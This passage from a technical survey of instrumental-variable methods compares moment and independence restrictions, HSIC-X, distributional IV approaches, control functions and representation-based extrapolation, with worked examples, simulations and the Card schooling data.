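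The independence restriction requires Z to be independent of Y − φ(X)·θ. It identifies θ0 if and only if τ = 0 is the only value for which Z is independent of U + φ(X)·τ.

θ0 is identifiable from the independence restriction whenever it is identifiable from the moment restriction (Proposition 2.1 of the paper), because any wrong function that satisfies the independence restriction also satisfies the moment restriction, whatever η is. The converse is false, as the examples below show. In the linear model X = MZ + V, a linear function satisfies both restrictions or neither, so independence adds nothing to identification in that case. It helps when Z does more than shift the covariates, or when the function is nonlinear.

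### Instruments that change only the spread

The first example in the proposition is

X = ZH + noise

Y = X + H + noise

where Z, H and the two noise terms are independent standard Gaussian variables. X has mean 0 at every value of Z, and so does the residual for any slope. Every slope therefore passes the moment restriction. With slope 1 − t, however, the variance of the residual given Z is (1 + tZ)² + t² + 1, which is constant only if t = 0. The independence restriction leaves only the causal slope.

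Least squares would also find the right slope here, because Z is negative as often as it is positive, so the correlation between X and H averages out to zero. It fails in a variant from the paper's simulations, X = H + Z·noise and Y = −2X − 4H + noise, where it gives a slope of −4 and a residual with variance 5 + 4Z² given Z. At the causal slope of −2, the residual variance is 17 for every Z. This is larger on average, but −2 is the only slope for which the residual's distribution does not depend on Z.

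An instrument that is independent of the covariate X can still be useful if it changes how X relates to the hidden confounder H. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X be H + noise when Z = 1 and −H + noise when Z = 0. H is symmetric around zero, so X has the same distribution in both groups, and Z would fail a textbook relevance check. But if Y = X + H + noise, the residual for slope 1 − t has variance 2t² + 2t + 2 when Z = 1 and 2t² − 2t + 2 when Z = 0. The variances are equal only when t = 0, which gives the true slope.

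### A binary instrument and a nonlinear function

Now let Z be 0 or 1, X = Z + H + noise and Y = f0(X) + H + noise, again with standard Gaussian H and noise. Suppose f0 is quadratic, so it has three unknown coefficients, including the intercept. The moment restriction gives only two equations, one for the mean residual at each value of Z. These don't determine f0, because X² − X − 2 has mean 0 given either value of Z. Adding any nonzero multiple of it to f0 therefore gives a wrong function that still satisfies both equations.

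If we subtract a(x² − x − 2), the residual has variance 10a² − 2a + 2 when Z = 0 and 10a² + 2a + 2 when Z = 1, so it can be independent of Z only if a = 0. The variances differ because X² − X is correlated with H negatively in the first group and positively in the second. Saengkyongam and colleagues treat the harder case of a cubic polynomial and reach the same conclusion.

The result depends on the confounding. If H had no effect on Y, the extra term would have the same distribution in both groups (by the symmetry of H + noise), and the residual would be independent of Z for every a. The independence restriction therefore identifies f0 when H affects Y but not when it doesn't, even though the joint distribution of Z and X is the same in both cases. Without confounding, least squares would suffice. If H enters Y with a small weight h, the two variances differ by 4ah, so the residual's dependence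 on Z is also hard to detect when confounding is weak.

So the forecaster cannot verify the identifiability condition from Z and X, whereas the rank condition involves nothing else. Proposition 2.2 makes this precise. One might hope that it is enough for Z to affect the distribution of φ(X)·τ for every τ other than zero, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not necessary because in the example where Z was independent of X, the causal slope was still identifiable. It is not sufficient because of models such as

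X = 2ZH + noise

Y = X − H + noise

with a binary Z. The variance of X is 5 when Z = 1 and 1 when Z = 0, so the effect of Z on X is plain to see. But Y contains +H in one group and −H in the other, so its distribution is the same in both. A slope of 0 therefore passes the independence restriction as well as the causal slope of 1. The paper's suggestion is to report every θ that a test of independence does not reject, which makes such ambiguity visible.

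### Earlier results on discrete instruments

Loh bounds the number of functions that remain possible when Z is binary and X takes K values, so that f0 consists of K unknown numbers. If U is independent of Z, each power of U has the same mean in both Z groups. The first K powers therefore give K polynomial equations. These have at most K! solutions for f0, or six when K = 3, provided that Z changes the probability of every proper subset of the values of X.

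Loh also proves that no assumption about Z and X alone can always guarantee a unique solution. For K ≥ 3 and any positive probabilities of the values of X in the two groups, there is a distribution of Y for which two different functions both have residuals independent of Z. The equation for the power K + 1 normally eliminates all the wrong solutions, and the exceptions form a set of measure zero. But the exceptions can be plausible, as with the absence of confounding in the quadratic example.

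Other results do not require the error to be additive. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem that Torgovitsky published in 2015 for instruments that take few values. Under this theorem, the causal function is identified if each equation contains a single unobserved variable and is strictly monotone in it. Control variables can also be used to identify non-additive models.

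These results had little effect on practice, partly because independence imposes infinitely many restrictions. The residual R is independent of Z if E[η(Z)ψ(R)] = E[η(Z)]E[ψ(R)] for all bounded continuous functions η and ψ, and it is not obvious which ψ to use. Dunker avoids choosing ψ by comparing the residual's distribution function at each value of Z with its overall distribution function, and solves the resulting nonlinear equation through repeated linear approximations. In simulations with one covariate and one continuous instrument, this method was more accurate than the standard method based on means. Dunker's method can use an estimate of the joint density of X, Y and Z, which is hard to obtain with many variables.

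### Measuring dependence with HSIC

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence with a single number. It relies on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is k(r, r′) = exp(−(r − r′)²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ determines how close two values must be to count as similar. With a kernel k for the residuals, a kernel l for Z and three independent observations (R, Z), (R′, Z′) and (R″, Z″), the definition is

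HSIC = E[k(R, R′) l(Z, Z′)] + E[k(R, R′)] E[l(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(R, R′) l(Z, Z″)].

If R and Z are independent, all three expectations reduce to the same product, and HSIC is zero. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if R and Z are independent. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) explains the idea through test functions: two variables are dependent if some function of one is correlated with some function of the other.

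If Z is binary with equally likely values and the kernel l is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC simplifies to (A + B − 2C)/8, where A is the average similarity of two residuals from the group with Z = 0, B is the same for Z = 1, and C is the average similarity of two residuals from different groups. If σ is very large, A + B − 2C is approximately the squared difference between the two group means, divided by σ². A difference in spread then hardly affects HSIC, and minimising HSIC comes close to imposing the moment restriction. If σ is very small, almost no two residuals count as similar and the estimate is mostly noise. A common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between observations.

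The estimate of HSIC from n observations uses the n × n matrices K and L of pairwise similarities and the centring matrix C = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, which subtracts averages. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) gives the estimate as the trace of KCLC divided by (n − 1)². HSIC-X omits the division, which does not change where the minimum lies.

### The algorithm

HSIC-X looks for the function whose residuals have the smallest estimated HSIC with Z. The function can be a weighted sum of known functions, a neural network or anything else that can be fitted by gradient descent.

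1. Choose a kernel for Z, Gaussian if Z is continuous and discrete otherwise, with any bandwidth set by the median heuristic.
2. Start from the least squares fit.
3. Compute the residuals and set the bandwidth of their Gaussian kernel by the median heuristic.
4. Take a number of gradient steps on small random batches of data, each of which lowers the estimated HSIC, then return to step 3 until the fit stops changing.
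5. Test whether the residuals are independent of Z. If the test rejects, restart from random parameters.
6. Add the mean residual to the fitted function.

The restarts are necessary because HSIC is not convex in the parameters, so gradient descent can stop at a poor local minimum. The last step is needed because independence does not determine the intercept. Adding a constant to f shifts every residual equally and leaves HSIC unchanged, so the method sets the intercept by assuming that U has mean zero. The algorithm also stops after a maximum number of restarts and returns its latest fit, even if the test still rejects independence. Users should therefore check the final p-value before relying on the estimate.

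### What the consistency theorem leaves open

The estimate converges to f0 uniformly over all x as the sample grows (Theorem 3.1), provided that the identifiability condition holds, f0 is a weighted sum of known bounded functions, the weights lie in a known compact (closed and bounded) set, and the kernels are smooth and fixed in advance. Any other measure of dependence that meets a few similar conditions could replace HSIC.

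The algorithm departs from these assumptions. It recomputes the bandwidth from the data, though using separate parts of the sample to choose the kernels and to fit the function could fix this. The theorem concerns the global minimiser of HSIC, which gradient descent may not find. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, and it covers the function φ(x) = x only if X is bounded.

The compact set has to limit the weights tightly enough to exclude wrong solutions whose residuals are almost independent of Z. In the example where Z was independent of X, a slope of −99 instead of the causal slope of 1 gives a residual of almost exactly 100X, with variances of 20,202 and 19,802 in the two groups. No test could reliably detect this 2% difference with 1,000 observations. Alternatively, one can add the prediction error to the objective, which Saengkyongam and colleagues do in a variant called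 HSIC-X-pen.

### Simulations

The main simulations of Saengkyongam and colleagues use 1,000 observations from

X = Z·noise + αZ + H

Y = f0(X) − 4H + noise

where Z is binary or Gaussian and α determines how strongly Z shifts the mean of X. The causal function is either −2x or a quadratic plus ten Gaussian bumps with random heights. Each result is an average over 10 simulated data sets.

When the methods were given the functions that make up f0, HSIC-X was clearly more accurate than two-stage least squares in almost every setting. Two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares at α = 0, where Z affects only the spread of X. It also did worse at every α when Z was binary and the function was nonlinear, because two values of Z cannot determine 12 weights. HSIC-X still improved on ordinary least squares in these settings. It was also more accurate than two-stage least squares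 where both can identify f0, presumably because the spread of the residuals contains extra information. Local minima did little harm, since a version of HSIC-X that started from the true weights performed about the same, except for a slight difference with the nonlinear function and binary Z.

In a second set of simulations, every method used a neural network with 64 hidden units to approximate f0. HSIC-X had lower error than least squares and two neural network methods based on the moment restriction, DeepIV and DeepGMM. As α increased, its accuracy approached that of a regression on unconfounded data.

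The design suits HSIC-X because Z always changes the spread of X, even when it also shifts the mean. Holovchak and colleagues tested HSIC-X without this advantage. In their simulations, X = Z + H + noise, so Z only shifts X, and Y = 3sin(2X) + 2X − 3H + noise. With 10,000 observations and either a binary or a continuous Z, HSIC-X recovered the sine curve about as well as their own method.

### The return to schooling

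Saengkyongam and colleagues also apply HSIC-X to data on 3,010 men from the National Longitudinal Survey of Young Men, which Card used in 1995 to estimate the effect of education on wages. They assume a linear effect and adjust for experience, race and region, because these may be related to both college proximity and wages.

| Method | Effect of one year of education on log wage | 95% interval |
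|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

An effect of 0.072 means that wages rise by about 7.5% per year of education, and 0.160 means about 17%. The interval for two-stage least squares contains the least squares estimate, so it does not show whether there is any confounding. The interval for HSIC-X is half as wide and excludes that estimate. Saengkyongam and colleagues interpret this as a gain in precision from using full independence.

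The HSIC-X interval could also be narrow because the independence assumption is slightly wrong. The interval contains the slopes for which a test does not reject independence. A slight violation brings every slope closer to rejection, including the true one, so the interval shrinks although the data are no more informative. We cannot tell from the table alone whether this has happened or the precision has really improved.

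The paper offers two ways to adjust for the other variables without testing conditional independence, and each requires a further assumption. The first subtracts from Z its predicted value given these variables and assumes that the remainder is independent of them. If Z is binary, this can hold only if the variables don't predict Z at all or predict it perfectly. The second adds the variables' effects to the equation for Y and assumes that the variables are independent of the hidden confounder. This is a strong assumption if, for example, one of the variables is work experience and the confounder is ability.

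### When the outcome error is not independent of Z

Under the equation Y = f0(X) + U, X has the same effect on everyone. Suppose instead that the slope varies between people with mean 1 and variance 0.25, independently of everything else. Let X = 2Z + V with a binary Z, and let U and V have variance 1. The residual at the average slope then has variance 1.25 when Z = 0 and 2.25 when Z = 1, because differences in slope change Y more when X is large. The average effect therefore violates the independence restriction but still satisfies the moment restriction. Such differences are plausible in the schooling data, since some people surely gain more from a year of education than others.

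Z can also change the variance of the outcome error directly, for instance if growing up near a college means growing up in a city where wages are more unequal. Let X = 0.5Z + V and Y = X + V + noise, where V has variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 when Z = 0 and 3 when Z = 1. The moment restriction still identifies the causal slope of 1. No slope makes the residual independent of Z, so HSIC-X chooses the slope that minimizes the dependence. With Gaussian V and noise and the median heuristic, HSIC is about 40% smaller at a slope of 0.3 than at the causal slope. The lower slope adds 0.7X to the residual, and this added variation makes the difference in spread between the groups relatively smaller. The least squares slope is 1.94, so HSIC-X greatly overcorrects for the confounding. The independence test should detect the problem with 1,000 observations but could easily miss it with 100.

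An analyst who trusts only the argument about means should therefore prefer the moment restriction, if it identifies f0. A large difference between the two estimates could mean that the independence assumption is false, but with a weak instrument it could also be due to chance.

### Methods for the whole distribution

Some later methods do not assume an additive error. Kook and Pfister (2024), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Distributional Causal Effects*, consider a binary treatment that may change the spread or shape of the outcome distribution as well as its mean. Their method, DIVE, replaces the residual with the rank of a person's outcome in the estimated distribution for the treatment they received. These ranks should be uniformly distributed and independent of Z, and DIVE uses HSIC to measure their dependence on Z.

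The distributional instrumental variable method (DIV) of Holovchak and colleagues also covers continuous covariates. It models X as a function of Z and noise, and Y as a function of X and noise, where the two noise terms may be dependent. Neural networks represent these functions and are trained so that simulated pairs (X, Y) match the real ones in distribution at each value of Z. Two-stage least squares cannot work when a linear outcome equation has two covariates and the only instrument is a single binary Z. Holovchak and colleagues prove that both causal slopes are still identifiable in this setting if Z does more than shift each covariate by a constant and each covariate is a strictly monotone function of its own noise term.

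In a simulation of this kind, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 observations reduced the average distance between the estimated and true slopes from 1.243 to 0.116 for HSIC-X and from 0.311 to 0.037 for DIV.

The difference was much larger when the outcome error was not additive. With Y = 0.5·log(1 + exp(2X − 3H + noise)), HSIC-X had a mean squared error between 0.333 and 2.693, depending on how strongly Z shifted the mean of X, while DIV had an error of 0.002 throughout. The independence test rejected the HSIC-X fits in every case, so a user would have known that something was wrong.

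With an additive error, HSIC-X was slightly more accurate than DIV at all three instrument strengths, with errors of 0.011 to 0.029 against 0.014 to 0.031. Holovchak and colleagues attribute its stability to the independence restriction, which holds in this design. But the restriction cannot explain the result in the weakest setting, where X depends on neither Z nor H. Every function of X has a residual independent of Z in that setting, so the restriction cannot help choose between functions. HSIC-X probably did well there because it starts from least squares, which is consistent when there is no confounding.

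## Control functions: separating the causal function from the confounding

NILE and HSIC-X look for a function whose residual is unrelated to Z, whereas control function methods estimate the confounding and include it in the regression. In the equation X = g(Z) + V, the hidden confounder can affect X only through the covariate error V, and the analyst can estimate V for every training observation because Z is known. A regression of Y on both X and V then has one part for the causal function and another for the confounding. Econometricians had used the idea for decades before *Nonparametric Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models* (Newey, Powell and Vella, 1999) developed it for nonlinear functions of unknown form.

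### The two regressions

For a fixed value of V, X varies only because Z varies, and Z is independent of U and V. Once V is known, X therefore carries no further information about U, and E[U | X, V] = E[U | V]. Since Y = f0(X) + U, it follows that

E[Y | X, V] = f0(X) + E[U | V].

The second term is the control function. In the schooling example, people with the same V have the same number of years of education above or below the average for people who grew up equally close to a college. Their education differs only because of where they grew up, so comparing their wages is like comparing the groups in an experiment.

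The method has two steps:

1. Regress X on Z and keep the residuals as estimates of V.
2. Regress Y on X and these residuals, using a model that is the sum of a function of X and a function of V.

The function of X estimates f0 up to a constant, which the assumption E[U] = 0 determines.

In the example with one covariate, where X = Z + V and Y = X + 2V + noise, regressing Y on X and V gives the causal slope, 1, and the slope of the control function, 2. Least squares estimates the coefficient of X from the part of X that V does not explain, which is Z. The control function method therefore gives the same slope as two-stage least squares when both regressions are linear.

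The first regression estimates V with error, which affects the precision of the second. With 1,000 observations, the standard error of the causal slope in the example is about 0.07, but ordinary regression software would report 0.03 because it treats the estimated V as exact. Newey and colleagues derive a large-sample distribution for their estimator that accounts for the first step, and show that the estimator converges at the optimal rate.

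A weak instrument makes the causal slope harder to separate from the confounding because X and V are then almost the same variable. If X = 0.1Z + V, the standard error rises to about 0.7, and the two effects are hard to distinguish with 1,000 observations. Han (2019) analyses this problem for the nonlinear model and proposes estimators for instruments that may be weak.

### Why nonparametric instrumental variables are harder to estimate

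The main alternative for nonlinear functions is the nonparametric instrumental variable approach that Newey and Powell published in 2003. It uses only the assumption that U has mean zero at every value of Z, which gives

E[Y | Z] = E[f0(X) | Z].

An ordinary regression estimates the left side. But on the right side, f0 appears only as an average over the values of X that occur at a given Z, so the analyst has to undo the averaging to recover f0. This is called an inverse problem, and NILE solves a version of it.

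Averaging f0(X) given Z smooths out its detail. Suppose X = Z + V, where V is standard Gaussian, and f0 contains the wave sin(3x). The mean of this wave given Z is 0.011·sin(3Z), so only about 1% of its height remains. For sin(5x), only four millionths remain. Conversely, an error of 0.01 in the estimate of E[Y | Z] can turn into a sin(3x) wave of height 0.9 in the estimate of f0. Penalizing wiggliness keeps such errors from dominating the estimate, but it also removes any real waves in f0.

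In the second regression of the control function method, the wave has its full height, because people with the same V still differ in X. The analyst can therefore use any method that estimates a conditional mean. Gnecco and colleagues give regression trees and nearest neighbours as examples. These methods would not solve the inverse problem unmodified, because they minimise the error in predicting Y from X, and f0 does not minimise that error when there is hidden confounding. Nonparametric instrumental variable estimators usually represent f0 by power series or splines instead.

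The control function method requires stronger assumptions than nonparametric instrumental variables. The latter require that only the zero function of X has conditional mean zero at every value of Z, but they don't otherwise restrict how X is generated. The control function method requires a correctly specified equation for X and a relation between U and V that is the same at every value of Z.

Suppose this relation changes with Z, so that U = ZV + noise, where Z and V are independent standard Gaussian variables and X = Z + V. U still has mean zero at every Z, so the equation for E[Y | Z] remains correct. But the second regression approximates ZV by a function of X plus a function of V, and the best approximation is (X² − 2)/3 − (V² − 1)/3. The estimate of f0 therefore converges to f0(x) + (x² − 2)/3, which includes a quadratic term that is not part of f0. An analyst could detect this by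 adding the product XV to the second regression, where it should have no effect if the model is correct.

The equation for X can also be wrong. Years of education, for example, are whole numbers, so if their average is 0.8 years higher near colleges than elsewhere, V takes different values in the two groups and cannot be independent of Z. The additive equation is then at best an approximation.

### When the split is unique

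The second regression can estimate the sum f0(X) + E[U | V], but this is useful only if there is a single way to split the sum. Suppose f(X) + k(V) is another way to write it. Then

f(X) − f0(X) = E[U | V] − k(V),

so a function of X equals a function of V. The split is unique, up to a constant, exactly when this is impossible for all the functions the analyst allows, except constants. If Z has no effect on X, for example, X and V differ only by a constant, and the split is completely arbitrary. It is also not unique if there are more covariates than directions in which Z moves them, which is the case the boosted control function is designed for.

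Gnecco and colleagues give two sets of sufficient conditions for uniqueness when Z moves every covariate. The first, adapted from Newey and colleagues, applies to continuous Z and requires f0 and the control function to be differentiable. The set of possible values of V and Z together must also have a convex interior and a boundary with probability zero.

The proof is short for one covariate. Suppose a(X) + c(V) = 0. Then

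a(g(z) + v) + c(v) = 0

for all values z and v in the region. The second term does not depend on z, so differentiating with respect to z gives g′(z)·a′(g(z) + v) = 0. Wherever Z affects X, g′(z) is not zero, so a′ must be zero. The function a is therefore flat throughout the range of X, and because the region is convex, this range has no gaps across which a could jump.

Without convexity, such jumps are possible. Let Z vary between 0 and 1, and let V be either between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3, as might happen with two very different types of people. Then X = Z + V is positive exactly when V is positive. If people with positive X have a higher average outcome, the cause could be a jump in f0 somewhere between −1 and 2 or a difference between the two types. More data cannot distinguish these explanations, because changing Z never moves anyone's X across the gap.

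### Categorical exogenous variables

The first set of conditions excludes a categorical Z, and smoothness alone does not help in that case. If Z is 0 or 1 and X = Z + V, then sin(2πX) = sin(2πV) for every observation. Adding sin(2πX) to f0 and subtracting sin(2πV) from the control function therefore leaves their sum unchanged.

The second set of conditions assumes that the control function is linear, which rules out the wave. The causal function f0 can then be any function, even a discontinuous one. Suppose two men have 16 years of education, but only one grew up near a college. The other reached the same level despite his location, so he has the higher V. If V goes with higher wages, he should earn more on average. The average wage gap between such men, divided by the difference in V, gives the slope of the control function. Subtracting the confounding from everyone's wage then leaves f0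 plus noise unrelated to X.

This comparison requires people with the same X in both groups. Formally, the distributions of X in the two groups must overlap, meaning that no set of values has probability one in one group and zero in the other. With several covariates, there must be enough overlapping pairs of groups for the differences between their means to span every direction in which Z moves X.

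In the step-function example from the first section, Y = V + noise and X = Z + V, with V uniform between −1 and 1. When Z is only −1 or 1, the sign of X determines Z, so the groups do not overlap and the method fails. If Z can also be 0, X is between −1 and 1 in the Z = 0 group, which overlaps with both other groups. At X = 0.5, V is 0.5 if Z = 0 and −0.5 if Z = 1, and the mean outcomes are the same as these values. So the slope of the control function is 1 and f0(0.5) = 0, which is correct. The requirement that the residual have mean zero at every Z selected the wrong function in this setting. But every comparison involves the Z = 0 group, so the precision depends mostly on the size of that group, which was only a sixth of the data.

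The same argument covers the model X = Z + H + noise, Y = f0(X) + H + noise with a binary Z and standard Gaussian H and noise. Here E[U | V] = V/2, and X can take any value for either value of Z. The control function method therefore determines f0, whatever its shape. Unlike the independence restriction, it does not require H to affect Y. The analyst can also check the overlap using only X and Z.

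Linearity of the control function is a restrictive assumption. It holds if U and V are jointly Gaussian, but it can fail even when H enters both equations linearly. For example, if H is −1 or 1 with equal probability and V is H plus standard Gaussian noise, then E[H | V] = tanh(V), which is S-shaped. Linearity implies that the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is the same at every X, which can be tested. With the S-shaped curve, this difference would shrink towards zero at extreme values of X.

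*Identification of Treatment Effects under Limited Exogenous Variation* (2018) finds a similar trade-off in models where the effect of X may vary with V. If the outcome depends on X through known functions whose coefficients can vary freely with V, a discrete instrument must have at least as many values as there are coefficients. With a binary Z, only two values of X occur at each V, which is enough to determine a line but not a parabola. If the coefficients instead depend on V in a known form, a binary instrument can be enough.

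The methods thus succeed and fail in different settings:

| Setting | Zero mean of the residual at every Z | Independence of the residual and Z | Control function |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = ZH + noise, linear f0, H affects Y | no | yes | no |
| X = Z + H + noise, binary Z, quadratic f0, H affects Y | no | yes | yes, if linear |
| The same, but H does not affect Y | no | no | yes, if linear |
| X = Z + V, U = ZV + noise, Gaussian Z and V | yes | no | no |

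In the first row, X has mean zero at every Z, so the first regression predicts zero everywhere and V equals X. In the last row, the spread of U depends on Z, so the independence restriction excludes the true causal function.

### When Z does more than shift X

The additive equation X = g(Z) + V requires a change in Z to shift everyone's X by the same amount. *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity* (Imbens and Newey, 2002) drops this requirement and the requirement that the outcome error be additive, for an economic reason. Suppose people choose the education that maximises their expected earnings minus its cost, and ability adds the same amount to earnings at every level of education. An extra year then has the same return for everyone, so able people have no reason to study longer, and education is unrelated to ability. In this model,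 the confounding that motivates using an instrument arises only if ability changes the return to education.

Their model is

X = h(Z, V)

Y = m(X, U)

where Z is independent of U and V together. V must be a single number, and X must be strictly increasing (or strictly decreasing) in V at each value of Z. U can have any number of components. Under these assumptions, a person's rank in the distribution of X among people with the same Z, F(X | Z), can replace V. For instance, if X = (1 + Z)V with a binary Z, the residual X − E[X | Z] is twice as spread out when Z = 1, but the person with the tenth-highest V out of 100 still has the tenth-highest X in either group.

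To estimate the rank, the method regresses an indicator of whether X is below a given value on functions of Z. It repeats this for each observed value of X and clips the estimates to between 0 and 1. It then regresses Y on X and the estimated rank, without assuming that their effects are additive. The convergence rate of this second regression's mean squared error is the sum of the first step's error rate and the rate the second regression would have if the ranks were known.

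Monotonicity in a single V excludes some simple models, such as X = ZH + noise, where two unobserved variables affect X. If H and the noise are standard Gaussian, someone whose X is one standard deviation above the mean has an expected H of 0.71 if Z = 1 but −0.71 if Z = −1. People with the same rank therefore differ systematically in H, and controlling for the rank does not remove the confounding. If X and Z are both continuous, monotonicity has no testable consequences, so the analyst has to defend it on economic grounds.

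The second regression shows how the average outcome changes with X among people of a given rank, but only at values of X that occur at that rank. Finding the average outcome if everyone had the same X requires averaging over all ranks, so each value of X must occur at every rank. Imbens and Newey call this support condition strong. If X = Z + V with standard Gaussian V and Z between −1 and 1, X is between 1.3 and 3.3 at rank 0.99 and between −3.3 and −1.3 at rank 0.01, so no value occurs at both ranks. An additive outcome equation avoids the problem because the effect of X is the same at every rank, and the analyst can combine comparisons over short ranges of X at different ranks into a complete curve.

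Estimating the average effect of a small increase in everyone's X doesn't require the full support condition, only comparisons near each person's current X. When the support condition fails, the published version, Imbens and Newey (2009), gives bounds instead of a single answer.

### Predicting when Z is known at test time

If Z is available only in training, the control function method provides an estimate of f0 and nothing else that a forecaster could use with a single covariate. Its error in the one-covariate example is then 5, as for any correct estimate of the causal function. If the forecaster also observes Z at test time, V = x − g(z) is known for each new observation, and the forecaster can keep the control function in the prediction:

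f0(x) + E[U | V = x − g(z)].

In the example, this predictor is x + 2(x − z) = 3x − 2z. Its residual is the noise, so its error stays at 1 however Z shifts. Confounding helps prediction here because the forecaster can tell which part of X comes from V and which from Z.

An ordinary regression of Y on X and Z would also find 3x − 2z in this linear example. The control function matters when the functions are nonlinear and Z takes new values. A flexible regression on X and Z has no data there, whereas the control function method can combine information about f0 from one value of Z with information about V from another. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) derives this prediction for X = MZ + V and any new value of Z. The prediction requires that M be known from training and that x be within the range where the training data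 determine f0. The distribution of V does not change, so V needs no extrapolation.

If the outcome is not additive, the regression of Y on X and the rank serves the same purpose. The support condition is then unnecessary, because the forecaster needs predictions only for combinations of X and rank that occur. However, new values of Z can produce combinations that never occurred in training.

The forecaster cannot compute g(z) directly from a label such as a new hospital. But g(z) is the mean of X in that hospital, so the forecaster can estimate it from patients whose outcomes are still unknown. In the example, using the mean of 20 other patients raises the error by 4/20 = 0.2, to 1.2. This estimate works only if V has mean zero in the new hospital too. If its patients are more severely ill on average, the mean of X includes part of the confounding, and the forecaster wrongly attributes that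 part to Z.

The prediction 3x − 2z also requires X to keep following its old equation. Suppose someone assigns X at random at test time, with mean 0 and variance 1, while Z also has variance 1. X − Z then contains no information about V, and 3x − 2z has an error of 13, compared with 5 for the causal function. A forecaster who knows Z should therefore use the control function to predict if only the distribution of Z shifts, but not if the shift may remove the confounding.

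### Predicting the effect of new values of Z

A related task is to predict the average outcome when Z is set to a value z* outside its training range, before observing X. For example, a government might want to predict the average outcome under a larger subsidy than any it has tried. Regressing Y on Z cannot determine this average, because models with the same E[Y | Z] throughout the training range can imply different average outcomes at z*.

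If X = MZ + V, the answer is the average of f0(Mz* + V) over the distribution of V. The analyst adds Mz* to each estimate of V from the training data, applies the estimated f0 and averages the results. This doesn't require extrapolating f0 if V has full support, meaning it can take values in any region, because X then covers every region in training even if Z does not. Extrapolation in Z depends entirely on the linear effect of Z on X, just as NILE's guarantee for new values of Z depended on knowing g at those values.

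Full support can still leave very few observations where they are needed. Suppose Z is uniform between −1 and 1 in training, V is standard Gaussian and X = Z + V. At z* = 3, half of the values of X exceed 3, and 16% exceed 4. In a training sample of 10,000, only about 42 observations exceed 3, and about 2 exceed 4. The estimate of f0 in this region will depend heavily on how the regression method interpolates and extrapolates from these few observations.

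### Learning the covariates from images or other raw data

Saengkyongam and colleagues extend this to the case where X is unobserved. The analyst sees only features W = r(X), where r is an unknown nonlinear function that never maps two different values of X to the same W. For example, W could be a camera image of a robot, X the positions of its joints, Z its action and Y its reward.

The analyst can replace X with any learned representation of the form AX + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant. Since X = MZ + V, this representation equals AMZ + AV + c, so Z still has a linear effect on it and the error is still independent of Z. The second regression then learns f0 as a function of the representation. Their Theorem 4 shows that this gives the correct average outcome for every new value of Z, and the correct prediction when W is known. The theorem assumes that f0 and the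 control function are differentiable, that V has full support and that the interior of the range of Z is convex.

The method finds such a representation by using the linear effect of Z a second time. The residual from a linear regression of the representation on Z should have mean zero at every value of Z. Most nonlinear distortions of X violate this. For example, if X = Z + V and V is standard Gaussian, the representation X + sin(X) has mean Z + 0.61·sin(Z) given Z, which is not linear in Z. A constant representation would satisfy the requirement, so the representation must also preserve all the information in X.

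According to Theorem 6, these two requirements hold exactly when the representation has the form AX + c. The theorem assumes that Z varies continuously in every direction, which excludes categorical variables, and that there are at least as many exogenous variables as components of X. It also assumes that the functions are smooth and that V has a smooth density from a class that includes Gaussian distributions and their mixtures.

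In practice, this first stage has the same difficulty as nonparametric instrumental variables. The representation X + sin(5X)/5 preserves all the information in X, and its mean given Z differs from a straight line by less than one millionth. The theorem excludes this representation, but any realistic sample would be too small to detect the deviation, so the method has to rely on the neural network being biased toward smoother representations.

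The algorithm, Rep4Ex-CF, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress W into a representation and reconstruct W from it. Add a penalty if the residual of the linear regression on Z has a mean that varies with Z.
2. Regress the representation on Z and keep the residuals as estimates of the covariate error.
3. Fit a neural network that predicts Y by the sum of a function of the representation and a function of the residuals.
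4. For a new value z*, add each residual to the predicted representation at z*, apply the first of these functions and average, with a correction for the constant.

The first experiment tests only the representation. X has two or four components, W has ten, r is a random neural network, and there are 1,000 observations. As the effect of Z on X increased, a linear function of the learned representation came to explain almost all the variation in the true X. Two autoencoders without the penalty did much worse.

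The second experiment tested predictions for new values of Z, using 10,000 observations. In the simplest case, f0(x) was −2x + 10·sin(x), the control function was v³/5, and Z was uniform between −γ and γ. A neural network that predicted Y from Z failed outside the training range. Rep4Ex-CF extrapolated better as γ rose from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.2, where it was almost perfect. In simulations with 2, 4 and 10 components, each component of Z was between −1 and 1 in training and between −3 and −1 at test time. Rep4Ex-CF had a much lower error than the neural network and did about as well as a version that received the true X.

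These are good results for the method, but every simulation has a linear effect of Z and a Gaussian V, as the theory requires. The only competitor in the prediction experiment was a regression of Y on Z, which cannot extrapolate correctly. There are no experiments with real data, where the effect of Z on an unobserved X might become nonlinear outside the training range, and a forecaster could not detect this in advance.

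## The boosted control function and its worst-case guarantee

The control function method recovers the causal function only if Z moves every covariate. Otherwise there are several ways to split E[Y | X, V] into a function of X and a function of V, and the training data don't determine which is right. A forecaster also can't compute V for new observations without observing Z at test time. The boosted control function, which Gnecco and colleagues published in its final form in 2026, deals with both problems. It starts from any of the possible splits and adds what can be predicted about the confounding from the combinations of covariates that Z does not move, which gives the same result for every split.

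### The model

The method is based on what Gnecco and colleagues call a simultaneous equation model for distribution generalization. The model has four parts: the causal function f0, a matrix M0, the joint distribution of U and V, and a set of possible distributions of Z. For each distribution of Z in the set, the equations

X = M0Z + V

Y = f0(X) + U

give a distribution of X and Y. U and V may depend on each other but are independent of Z. One distribution in the set produced the training data, and any other may produce the test data.

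M0 can have any rank q from 0 to the number of covariates p. In the schooling example, college proximity is a single exogenous variable, so it can move the covariates in only one direction, however many covariates there are.

As the first section showed, Z may also affect Y directly if X and V together determine the effect. Gnecco and colleagues call this condition projectability. For a direct effect αᵀZ, it requires α = M0ᵀδ for some vector δ, which holds whenever the columns of M0 are linearly independent.

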